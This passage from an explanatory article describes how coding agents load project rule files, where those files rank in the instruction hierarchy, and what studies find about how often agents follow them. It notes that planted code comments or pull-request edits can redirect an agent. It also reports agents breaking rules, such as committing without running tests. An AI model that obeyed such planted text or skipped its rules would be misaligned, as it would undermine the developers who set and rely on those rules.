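After collecting the files, the harness adds them to the model's input, in a place that depends on the tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md "as a user message after the system prompt", the same kind of message that carries the user's own requests. Cursor puts its rules at the start of the context and describes them as system-level instructions. According to the Codex source change, the AGENTS.md files from the root to the working folder come with the developer message, which carries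 instructions from whoever built the application. The change is undated, so Codex may place the files differently now.

The rule is then a small part of a long text. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative token counts for an example session (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens, the project's CLAUDE.md 1,800 and the developer's request 45. The agent then reads four source files, which add 6,900. By the time it makes its first edit, the context holds almost 17,000 tokens, about a tenth of them from the project's CLAUDE.md. A single rule like "Do not edit files under generated/" would take up roughly ten tokens.

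Model makers train their models to give some sources of text more weight than others, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, every item in the agent's initial input has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Tool output ranks below instructions because it can contain text from anyone, including someone trying to mislead the agent.

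This is why a rule file ranks above the code an agent reads. Suppose a comment in the shop's code says to correct generated/client.py by hand whenever the build fails. The agent gets that comment by asking the harness to read a file, so it arrives as tool output, while the rule against editing generated/ arrived as an instruction. A model that has learned the hierarchy should follow the rule and treat the comment as information about the code.

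Training only makes this behavior more likely, though, and the harness doesn't compare the two texts and delete the weaker one. The distinction is also less clear when the model finds a rule file itself, as Codex expects it to do in deeper folders, because the text then arrives as tool output, like that of any other file. The Codex prompt covers this case with an instruction to obey every AGENTS.md that applies to a file the model changes.

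A rule file doesn't outrank the person using the agent. In the Codex prompt, direct instructions from the system, developer or user take precedence over AGENTS.md. If a project's AGENTS.md forbids editing generated files but a contributor types "fix the typo in generated/client.py", the agent is right to make the edit.

Because of the file's rank, it also matters who can change it. When Copilot reviews a pull request, it takes its instructions from the branch with the proposed changes, not the branch they would be merged into. GitHub presents this as a convenience, since a team can test new instructions before merging them. But it also lets contributors change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. Claude Code guards against a related risk by asking the user for approval before a project's rule file brings in text from outside the working folder.

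Most vendors say that the text is guidance. Anthropic says of CLAUDE.md that "there's no guarantee of strict compliance, especially for vague or conflicting instructions". Microsoft says that instructions "don't guarantee compliance or replace tests, code review, or security controls". GitHub warns that Copilot may not follow instructions the same way every time because AI is non-deterministic. Cursor acknowledges that some teams use enforced rules for internal compliance, but adds that "AI guidance should not be your only security control". OpenAI's guide to AGENTS.md has no comparable warning.

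Claude Code users who want a rule to rank higher can add it to the system prompt with the `--append-system-prompt` option. Anthropic recommends this mainly for scripts, because the user has to pass the text when starting the program. The option still doesn't enforce the rule.

### What happens in a long session

File contents and command output can fill the context window during a long task. As Claude Code approaches the limit, it replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. A user can also start compaction with `/compact`. The summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical ideas, important code, errors and their fixes, and unfinished tasks. It drops the full tool output and the model's intermediate reasoning.

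A rule in the CLAUDE.md at the project's root survives compaction because Claude Code rereads the file from disk and puts it back into the context. Rules from deeper folders and rules with a path pattern enter the conversation when the agent touches the relevant files, so compaction summarises them along with everything else, as Anthropic explains. They return in full only when the agent next works with a matching file. Until then, the agent has only what the summary kept of them. For a rule that must persist, Anthropic advises removing its path pattern or moving it to the root file.

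Compaction can also drop instructions that a developer typed into the chat. If the developer said early on, "leave the refund code alone today", the agent will know about it after compaction only if the summary includes it. A line in CLAUDE.md would survive, but a temporary request doesn't belong in a file that the whole team shares. CLAUDE.local.md is a better place for it, provided the project doesn't depend on AGENTS.md.

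OpenAI's guide to AGENTS.md, Cursor's documentation on rules and GitHub's guide to instructions for Copilot CLI don't cover summarising. A user who suspects one of these tools has lost a rule can start a new session, and the harness should load the standing files again.

### Why a committed rule may be missing

A rule can fail to reach the model because its folder is never visited, its pattern doesn't match, or its file is misnamed. Cursor ignores ordinary Markdown files (.md) in .cursor/rules because project rules there must end in .mdc. A misnamed file still looks normal to people reading the repository.

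A rule can also reach one feature of a product but not another. Cursor applies its rules to the chat agent but not to Tab completion, Inline Edit or Bugbot, its tool for reviewing pull requests. GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions* lists AGENTS.md for Copilot's cloud agent but not for Copilot code review, but GitHub's general page on instructions implies that code review reads it too. A team that wants Copilot to review code by its rules would be safer putting them in copilot-instructions.md, which both pages list for review on GitHub's website.

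Size limits affect fewer projects. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words. That is many times the length of a typical AGENTS.md. Codex adds files from the root downwards, so an oversized root file would presumably leave no room for the more specific files below it. OpenAI suggests raising the limit or splitting the text across folders.

Claude Code loads a root file in full unless it exceeds 4 MiB, in which case it skips the file entirely. For files that load during the session, the limit is 40,000 characters if the model has a context window of 200,000 tokens. If a file is longer than that, Claude Code gives the model the start of the file and a note to read the rest. The model doesn't see a prohibition at the end of the file until it reads that far.

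A rule may also fail to reach a subagent, because each subagent works in its own context. In Claude Code, most subagents load their own copy of CLAUDE.md. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents don't, which Anthropic says keeps research fast and cheap. Explore can only read, so it can't break the rule about generated/ itself. But a plan made without the rule could propose editing a generated file, and the main agent, which has the rule, would have to notice the mistake. Projects can also define subagents that don't load CLAUDE.md, and some of those may be able to edit files.

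The rule may also be in a document that no harness loads. Many projects mention a contributor guide or security policy in the rule file, but mentioning a document doesn't load it. Microsoft notes that a link doesn't guarantee that the contents reach the model. GitHub says that telling Copilot to follow a style guide in another repository may not work as intended.

Some harnesses let a rule file import other documents. In Claude Code, a line such as `@docs/policy.md` in CLAUDE.md inserts the whole document when the file is loaded. Imported files can import others, up to four steps deep. If a path is in backticks, Claude Code treats it as plain text. Copilot CLI uses the same @ sign but accepts only files within the repository, and it doesn't expand imports in GEMINI.md or in path-specific files. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention imports for Codex, so a shared AGENTS.md that consists mainly of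 imports might give Claude Code the full policy and Codex only a list of filenames. Rules that every agent needs should be in AGENTS.md itself.

Finally, the context may hold an old version of the rule file. Suppose the agent edits a generated file, and the developer adds a rule against it to CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, Claude Code picks up the change only at the next compaction, when the user opens the file with `/memory`, or in the next session. Copilot CLI users have to leave the session and resume it or start a new one, and Codex users have to restart. A developer who keeps working without reloading the file may see the same mistake again and wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the new rule.

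### Checking what loaded

Microsoft suggests checking whether a file was discovered, included and followed before adding more rules. Each failure needs a different fix. For example, wording a rule more strongly does nothing if the harness never found the file.

In Claude Code, the "Memory files" section of `/context all` lists the files loaded at launch. Files from deeper folders don't appear there, but the terminal shows a line beginning with "Loaded" when one loads. A project can also use the InstructionsLoaded hook to log which files loaded, when and why. In Copilot CLI, `/instructions` shows the files it found and lets the user switch individual ones off. Cursor lists all rules and their status under Customize. In VS Code, the References section of a response can show whether a file was included, and the Agent Debug Logs contain the request itself.

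For Codex, OpenAI suggests asking the agent to summarise its current instructions or list their sources. This is quick, but the model might omit a file or describe it wrongly. The log in ~/.codex/log is better evidence because the harness writes it.

A list of loaded files doesn't show whether the agent follows them. To test this, Microsoft recommends starting a new chat and giving the agent a small task whose result depends on the rule, without repeating the rule in the request. In the shop's repository, the developer could ask for a change to a function that exists only in generated/client.py, then check which files changed. An agent that follows the rule would look for the source the file is generated from, or stop and ask.

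## How often do agents follow the rules they are given?

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* that agents in real projects followed the average rule in about 60% of the commits it applied to. Other published rates range from 0% to 99%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as following a rule and the total they divide by.

### Which rules leave evidence

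A reviewer can check the sample file's "Use logging, not print" by reading the code. "Run the tests before finishing" is harder to check, because two agents can hand in identical code when only one of them ran the tests. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, sort rules by the evidence a checker needs:

| Evidence | What the checker opens | Example |
|---|---|---|
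| Output | The finished files or the commit message | Keep the first line of a commit message to 71 characters |
| Differential | The project before and after the change | A new test must fail on the old code and pass on the new |
| Trajectory | A record of what the agent did | Run the tests before committing |
| Judgement | Nothing, so a person has to decide | Do not write confusing code |

Dang and colleagues turned 823 rules from twelve Python projects into automatic checks for a benchmark called SWE-CC. Of these, 684 need only the output, 66 need a before-and-after comparison and 73 need a record of the agent's actions. They left out rules that call for judgement.

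Voria and colleagues estimated how many rules in real rule files leave evidence in a commit. They found 8,726 explicit instructions to take a concrete action, and a language model classified about a quarter of them as leaving no evidence. One example is "run the linter" (a program that checks for style errors and likely bugs). The true share is probably higher, because the model tended to classify too many rules as checkable. In a sample that a researcher reviewed by hand, about half left no evidence.

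### What the rate counts

Suppose a rule requires a comment in every new function, and an agent writes ten functions and forgets the comment in one. Its compliance rate is 90% per function, but the session as a whole counts as a violation.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added a rule requiring a comment in each function to the rule files in 86 tasks. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment. Between 0% and 78% of sessions complied, depending on the model and the rule's wording. The rate would probably be higher if compliance were counted per function.

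Having several rules in one session has the same effect. An agent that follows 21 of 22 rules has a per-rule compliance rate of 95% but still leaves one violation for a reviewer to find.

Researchers also have to decide when a rule applies. A rule about Python function names does not apply to a commit that changes only a configuration file, and counting that commit as compliant would inflate the rate. But leaving such cases out can give an agent a higher score for doing less. Dang and colleagues give the example of a one-line commit without a pull request description, which scores 100% because it follows all six rules that apply to it. A submission with a full commit message, a description and a release note is subject to 24 rules and follows 23, so it scores 96%, although most maintainers would prefer it.

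### Rules in real projects

Voria and colleagues combined the rule files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had collected with a dataset of commits by coding agents. They matched each commit to the version of the rule file that was current at the time. This gave them 621 versions, which they call snapshots, and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, across 268 repositories. They included only commits with strong evidence that an agent wrote them, such as a bot account.

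The files contained thousands of different rules, so the researchers had a language model write a script to check each one. Each script receives the changed files before and after the commit, the commit message and the branch name, and returns yes or no.

The model could easily write a bad script, so for each rule it wrote ten candidates and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another of the ten scripts got mostly the same pairs right. They then ran each accepted script on the real commits that touched the relevant file types.

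Many rules dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the rule files | 14,902 |
| Explicit and asking for a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Judged checkable from a commit | 6,552 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 |
| With at least one commit to check | 2,053 |

The results therefore cover about one in seven of the original instructions. Security rules are especially scarce, with only 18 in the last row.

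For these 2,053 rules, the mean compliance rate per rule was 59.8% and the median was 100%. Agents followed 1,116 rules (54.4%) in every commit checked, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some but not all.

This split is partly due to small samples. The median rule had three applicable commits, and 540 rules had just one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But among the 819 rules with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%. If agents had followed those rules at random, with a 60% chance on each commit, fewer than 9% of the rules would have scored at either extreme.

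Faulty scripts may explain some of the rest. A researcher reviewed 94 accepted scripts and found that 27 of them (29%) did not test their rule correctly. Most often, the script treated an example in the rule file as a requirement. Given a rule to name test files clearly, "e.g., test_login.py", such a script might reject every other name, and an agent that followed the rule perfectly would appear never to follow it. The scripts also checked whole files, so they could count violations that were there before the agent made its edit.

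Other errors make agents look more compliant than they are. When a commit contains nothing relevant to the rule, 62.3% of the accepted scripts mark the rule as followed. The researchers tried to exclude such commits, but they filtered only by file type, so some probably remained. In places they call their figure for broken rules a minimum. That seems too confident, since overly strict scripts raise the figure, and they acknowledge elsewhere that they can't determine the net effect.

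It is also unclear how much of the behaviour was due to the rule file, since agents may have followed many of the rules by default. Cai and colleagues found 49% compliance in commits made before someone added or changed the rule. Conversely, Voria and colleagues knew which version of a file was in the repository but not whether the harness had loaded it, so the 37.3% could easily include rules that never reached the model.

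### Differences by category and agent

The table shows the categories with at least 40 evaluated rules.

| Category | Rules evaluated | Mean compliance rate per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
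| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

The only well-supported difference between categories is that agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing. This remained true when Voria and colleagues included only rules with at least three applicable commits, or at least five. Rules about the development process, such as how to format a commit message, had the lowest compliance rate in the table, but only seven of those 50 rules had five or more applicable commits, so their true rate could be quite different.

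Copilot's mean compliance rate per rule was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained for rules with more evidence, but its lead over Codex, for which there were only 117 rules, did not. Even the lead over Claude Code doesn't show that Copilot is better at following rules, because the agents worked in different repositories with different rules, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

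### Working fixes that break the rules

Commits show only what an agent submitted. For SWE-CC, Dang and colleagues also recorded what the agent did along the way, using 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects with tests that check whether a fix works. The benchmark normally requires only a fix, but here the agent also had to commit the change and write a pull request, as an outside contributor would. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

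Most of the rules came from the projects' contributor guides, which a harness doesn't normally load. In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave the agent the guides' location in the prompt and told it to consult them before starting. Agents tried to fetch a guide in only 28.9% of runs and obtained some of the text in 12.6%. In the other version, the researchers put the rules in a local file and told the agent to read it, and agents opened that file in 91.6% of runs. The second version is closer to what happens when a rule file loads properly.

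When agents had to find the rules themselves, about 83% of their fixes passed the project's tests. In the runs with a working fix, they still broke an average of 7.7 rules, out of about 22.6 that applied to a run. When the researchers supplied the rules, the average fell only to 6.6. In one Django task, for example, an agent fixed the bug and passed every test, but wrote a new test with `assertTrue` where Django's guide requires `assertIs`.

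The paper reports several failure rates for these experiments, and they are easy to mix up:

| Share of rules broken | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 34.1% | 7.7 broken rules out of the 22.6 that applied |
| 43.1% | Broken rules out of those with a verdict, averaged over all models and both harnesses, when agents had to find the rules |
| 44.7% | The same for GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenHands |
| Nearly 30% | The same for the best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands, with the rules supplied |

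The first two rates differ because some checks were inconclusive. For example, checking a rule might require a full test run that the stored record didn't include. Only about 18 of the rules that applied to a run received a verdict, and 7.7 out of 18 is about 43%. In the 34.1% figure, every undecided rule in effect counts as kept, so 43.1% is the better estimate of how often agents broke a rule.

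Supplying the rules helped most where agents would have had trouble guessing them. For example, Django requires commit messages in the past tense with a full stop at the end, the opposite of the convention in most projects. Compliance with git and commit conventions rose from about 62% to 89% when agents were given the rules. Compliance with language and framework style barely changed, from 84% to about 86%, presumably because models write in the usual style anyway.

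Rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which tools were used, had the lowest compliance rate, which rose from about 18% to only 29%. An agent working alone cannot follow some of these rules, because they require a person to confirm that they have read and understood the change. The benchmark still counts these unmet rules as violations.

In runs with a working fix, 50.3% of the violations were in the agent's actions, such as committing without running the tests. A study based on commits would have missed these. The checks also seem more reliable than the scripts in Voria and colleagues' study. Two engineers reviewed 150 of the checks and on average accepted about 87%, after adjusting for project size.

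### A higher rate, and a much lower one

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OctoBench*, found higher rates per rule. They built 217 tasks for Claude Code and two other harnesses, Kilo and Droid. Each task has a checklist of about 33 yes-or-no questions on whether the agent followed its instructions. To write a checklist, the researchers had an agent attempt the task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then listed the instructions that had come up, and people reviewed the list together with a language model. After each test run, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each marked the agent's work against the checklist. (The last two were also among the models being tested, though the rankings hardly changed with the judge.)

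In one study, eight models passed an average of 79.75% to 85.64% of the checks in each task, but they passed every check in only 9.66% to 28.11% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both measures.

These numbers cover much more than rule files. The checks come from seven sources, including the system prompt, the user's request and the descriptions of tools, and only 54% of the tasks include an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Models did much better on the checks drawn from those files, passing roughly 89% to 99% of them. Some models passed only 41% of the checks on skills, which pulled the average down.

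The rates for rule files may somewhat overstate how well agents follow rules in practice. The researchers chose rules that an agent either clearly follows or clearly breaks, avoided conflicting instructions, and designed each task so that a capable agent could complete it. The tasks built mainly around AGENTS.md use only three environments, so the results could differ in other projects.

### Why the studies disagree

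| Study | Rules | Counted per | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | Checkable rules in real rule files | Rule | 59.8% |
| Dang and colleagues | Contributor rules the agent had to find | Rule with a verdict | 56.9% |
| Dang and colleagues | The same rules, supplied in a file | Rule with a verdict | 65.7% |
| Ding and colleagues | Instructions from seven sources | Check | 79.75–85.64% |
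| Ding and colleagues | The same instructions | Task, all checks passed | 9.66–28.11% |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | One added rule | Session, all functions correct | 0–78% |

The unit of measurement strongly affects how reliable agents appear. The two rows for Ding and colleagues describe the same runs, but the agents look fairly dependable in one and very unreliable in the other. The rate per task or session is the better guide to whether a pull request will need corrections.

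Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. SWE-CC contains many local customs that a model could not know without reading them. Only 12 of its 823 rules have a close match in another project, and some contradict each other. Django, for instance, requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found 0% compliance with rules that required agents to refuse a task or hand it over to a person.

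Researchers who see only the commits from a real project can't tell whether the developer told the agent to ignore a rule or had it correct a violation before committing. In a controlled task, they know exactly what the agent had to do, but their choice of tasks limits which rules come up. SWE-CC's tasks are all bug fixes, and 304 of its 823 rules did not apply in any of the 8,000 runs.

The studies also involved different models. Voria and colleagues used rule files collected in 2025, so many of the agents that made those commits probably ran models that are now old. The controlled experiments used newer models, but each of the main developers has released stronger ones since. Agents may now follow rules more often, although none of these studies can show how much more.

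For a clear rule that has definitely reached the model, the most relevant figure is probably the 89% to 99% compliance for rule files in OctoBench. For all the rules a team has accumulated in its file over the years, I expect compliance closer to the 60% in real projects, because that figure also reflects vague rules and files that failed to load.

### The arithmetic of many rules

Even a high rate per rule can leave many sessions with a violation. Suppose 22 rules apply in a session, about as many as in SWE-CC, and the agent keeps each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps them all is p multiplied by itself 22 times:

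```
chance of keeping all 22 rules = p^22

p = 0.98:  0.98^22 = 0.64
p = 0.85:  0.85^22 = 0.03
```

An agent that follows each rule 98% of the time therefore follows all of them in about 64% of sessions. At 85% per rule, that falls to about 3%. To follow every rule in nine sessions out of ten, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every rule is equally likely to be followed and that each result is independent of the others. The all-or-nothing pattern in real projects contradicts this, since an agent that broke a rule in one commit usually broke the same rule in the next. If an agent always follows 21 of the 22 rules and never follows the last one, its average is 95%. The formula then predicts that about 36% of sessions will have no violation, but every session will have one.

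Failures can also be concentrated in certain sessions, which leaves more sessions with no failures. With 33 checks and a pass rate of 85.64%, the formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.5 would pass every check in fewer than 1% of the OctoBench tasks, but it did so in 28%. Some checks didn't apply in every run, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The average rate per rule is therefore a poor guide to how many sessions will be free of violations, so a team has to count those sessions directly. Rules that an agent never follows are at least easy to find, because anyone who checks the first session in which the rule applies will see the violation. If an agent breaks a rule 15% of the time, there is a 61% chance that three sessions will pass without a violation.

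## What changes the odds that a loaded rule is followed?

Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence". HumanLayer's *Writing a good CLAUDE.md* puts the general consensus at 300 lines and adds that shorter is even better. *How to Write an AGENTS.md That Actually Works* recommends putting critical rules at the top, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises giving the reason for an instruction. Little of this advice rests on experiments that change one thing at a time, but two such experiments appeared in 2026.

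### One trivial rule in many files

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, put one rule in a project's CLAUDE.md and varied the rest of the file. The rule told the agent to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, which an internal audit system supposedly needed. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs, and a script can check for it. In sessions without the rule, agents wrote it in none of 1,669 functions, so when the comment did appear, the rule was the reason.

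McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most of them using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small template for building websites. Each version of the file was tested in 50 sessions, ten for each of five tasks. Every session was a single request, so the results don't cover long conversations, in which the harness may lose some rules when it summarises earlier messages.

| What McMillan varied | Levels | Compliance rate per function |
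|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four factors had a detectable effect, but the experiment may have been too small to find one. To check, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The Bayes factor for length was 0.096, so the data were about ten times as probable if length had no effect as if it had one. For the contradicting rule it was 0.053, so the data were about nineteen times as probable if the rule had no effect. These figures depend on the effect size assumed in the alternative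 hypothesis, but under all four assumptions McMillan tried, the data were more than four times as probable with no effect.

The results for position and number of files have no such support, so they are only failures to detect an effect. McMillan says the design rules out differences above about 6 percentage points for these two factors, but that looks too strong. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than on line 2, and the margin of error was about as large, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to nearly 12 points.

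### Short files and rules at the top

Across the file lengths McMillan tested, agents were not measurably more likely to miss the rule in a longer file. They did slightly better with the 500-line version than with the 25-line one. McMillan did not test files of several thousand lines, which some repositories have. A shorter file still leaves more of the context window for code.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) makes a different case for brevity. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those models evidently didn't need most of that text, but the evaluations don't show whether they followed the remaining instructions more often.

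OpenAI says a short, accurate AGENTS.md is more useful than a long file of vague rules. This is plausible, but McMillan's experiment tested only the part about length, because the target rule was specific in every version of the file.

Advice on position is less consistent. *How to Write an AGENTS.md That Actually Works* recommends the top because earlier lines supposedly carry more weight. Its evidence is that an agent once ran a database migration (a change to the database's structure) without asking, and never did so again after the author added a rule. This is one incident with no comparison, so the rule's position may not have mattered. Anthropic, however, says its earlier models sometimes paid more attention to instructions at the end of the context than to those at the start.

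McMillan's test of position also covers only a small part of the context window. A 250-line file is roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, so moving a rule from the top to the bottom shifts it by far fewer tokens than an agent may read in code during a task. Earlier research that McMillan cites found that models answering questions about long texts did worst with information in the middle. McMillan found no sign of that pattern within the rule file, but the texts in the earlier research were much longer.

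### Contradicting rules

The contradicting rule in McMillan's AGENTS.md allowed comments above functions but never inside them. Agents added the marker just as often with this rule in the context as without it. This suggests that a contradictory sentence in a second file won't necessarily cancel a rule in the first.

But every function with the marker broke the rule in AGENTS.md. An agent given two incompatible rules has to break one of them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a project called inkline, whose file puts new components in `packages/ui/components` in one place and in `packages/components` in another. McMillan's result gives no reason to expect agents to choose the folder the team wants. Inkline's two instructions are also equally specific, whereas an agent could have read McMillan's marker as an exception to a general rule about comments.

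### More rules at once

McMillan made the file longer, but didn't systematically vary how many rules applied to the same piece of work. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) varied that number, using short essays instead of code. Five models each wrote essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, most of which specified words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No other model reached 2% at 80 rules, and none wrote a fully compliant essay with 120 or more.

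Some of this decline is simple arithmetic, since more rules mean more chances to break one. But if Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 80 as at 10, and independently of the others, about 60% of its essays would still have been fully compliant:

```
all 10 rules kept:           0.938
expected for all 80 rules:   0.938^8 = 0.60
observed for all 80 rules:   0
```

The model must therefore have followed individual rules less reliably as their number grew, or some of the rules must have been hard to satisfy together. This casts doubt on Schmid's claim in *Writing a Good AGENTS.md*, made without a test, that the best models can "reliably follow" about 150 to 200 instructions. If the claim means following all of them at once, none of Eliav's models came close to doing so.

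An essay is a hard test because 80 rules about wording all apply to the same few paragraphs. Most rules in a rule file don't apply to most edits. When only three of a file's 80 rules concern the function being edited, the file may be much easier to follow than the rules for Eliav's essays, but neither experiment measured this.

Eliav also varied the formatting and placement of the rules. Claude Sonnet 5's compliance per rule differed by at most about one point between Markdown and plain text, although Anthropic says that Claude follows headings and bullets more easily than dense paragraphs. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5. The same move raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, so a placement that helps one agent may hurt another.

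### The task makes a larger difference

The task affected compliance more than anything McMillan changed in the file:

| Task | Average functions per session | Compliance rate per function |
|---|---|---|
| Add a page that reports whether the site is running | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Build a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |
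| Rework an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |

The last two tasks involve similar amounts of code, but their rates differ by 26.2 points. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code. McMillan warns against concluding that agents follow rules less often when they edit code than when they write new code, because the two tasks differ in many other ways and there is only one of each kind.

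Compliance also varied with the project and the model. With the same CLAUDE.md, it was 67.7% on the website template and 56.7% on Umami, a larger analytics program. On the template, compliance was only 54.9% with Claude Opus 4.6, although that was Anthropic's more capable model at the time. A team that measures compliance in one project can't assume the same rate in another, even with the same file.

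Agents acknowledged the rule in only 112 of 1,150 sessions, and even in those sessions, 28% of the functions lacked the marker.

### Compliance falls as the agent writes more

McMillan also noticed that the odds of an agent following the rule fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function in a session (odds ratio 0.944).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5.6% drop in the odds is not a drop of 5.6 percentage points. At 90% compliance the odds are 9, because the agent adds the marker nine times for each time it leaves it out. One more function lowers the odds to about 8.5, or 89.5% compliance. After 15 more, the loss is substantial:

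```
odds at 90% compliance:        0.90 / 0.10 = 9
after 15 further functions:    9 × 0.944^15 = 3.79
compliance rate:               3.79 / (3.79 + 1) = 0.79
```

This smooth curve is an average over very different sessions. On the login system, compliance fell early and then recovered, so there was no overall downward trend. The dashboard had an odds ratio of 0.831, which would take an agent from 90% compliance to about 36% over the same 15 functions. Agents left out the marker at least once in about two thirds of the sessions, typically first at the fourth function. After that first omission, they still added the marker to 55% of functions, so one omission didn't mean they had dropped the rule permanently.

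The kind of file also mattered. In the dashboard task, compliance stayed high in page and layout files. In component files, which contain the parts of a page, it fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in functions 4 to 15 and 14% in functions 16 to 23. A reviewer who checked only the first few functions, or only the main page, would have thought the agent was following the rule.

McMillan had not planned to study this decline and says it needs independent replication. The direction was also downward with Claude Opus 4.6 and in Umami, which makes a fluke less likely.

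*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a related, preregistered prediction. Four agents worked through small projects in three steps with a 278-word rule file. If the rules' effect weakened over time, automatic checkers should have flagged more bugs per 100 new lines in the third step than in the first. The rate rose by 2.18, but the margin of error ran from a drop of 0.08 to a rise of 4.96, so the result was inconclusive. The measure was also poor, because all 31 flags Dhuri reviewed for the study's main comparison were false alarms.

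### Four ways to phrase a rule

Tsuchida and colleagues varied the wording of the rule, which McMillan had kept fixed. They used a Python version of the marker and 86 programming tasks from ten repositories that already had a rule file. They added the rule as the last line of the file in one of four phrasings and ran every task three times with each phrasing. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ran in a harness called qwen-code.

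The table shows the share of sessions in which every function the agent added or changed had the marker.

| Phrasing, in short | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: mark every function you add or change | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| With a reason: the same, because an audit system needs the marker | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
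| Conditional: if you add or change a function, mark it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition: never add or change a function without the marker | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Tsuchida and colleagues found that three of the four models followed conditional rules less often than direct rules or rules that gave a reason. For the fourth, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied, they found no significant difference between any of the phrasings. The result for the other three models is the most useful one for someone editing a rule file, because a conditional rule is easy to reword as a direct one.

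Giving a reason had no consistent benefit. It made no difference for Claude Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and tripled it for gpt-oss-120b. But Anthropic recommends reasons partly because the model can generalise from them. Its example is a rule against ellipses, which explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model that knows this might also avoid other symbols that are hard to pronounce. This test couldn't measure that kind of generalisation because the reason for the audit marker doesn't suggest anything else to do.

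The prohibition did badly with Claude Sonnet 5. This matters because developers who correct an agent's errors usually add new negative constraints, according to a survey by Cai and colleagues cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). Anthropic advises telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do, and the Claude Sonnet 5 result fits that advice. For Claude Opus 5, the gap between the direct rule and the prohibition was not statistically significant. The tested prohibition is also unusual because it uses "never" and "without" to require an extra step. Tsuchida and colleagues didn't test a rule to leave something alone, such as "Do not edit files under generated/".

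Scoring by session makes the gaps between phrasings look larger than scoring by function would, because one missing marker fails a whole session. Suppose each session has five functions and the agent marks each one independently. A rate of 78.0% per session then corresponds to 95.2% per function, and 64.2% to 91.5%. A gap of almost 14 points in the session rate would come from a gap of less than 4 points in the function rate.

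Tsuchida and colleagues also used only one sentence for each phrasing, so some of the difference may be due to the particular wording. The spread between phrasings was 54 points for the less capable of the two Claude models and 14 for the other. Wording may therefore matter less as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A team whose developers use different agents should test a reworded rule on each of them.

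### What might cause the differences

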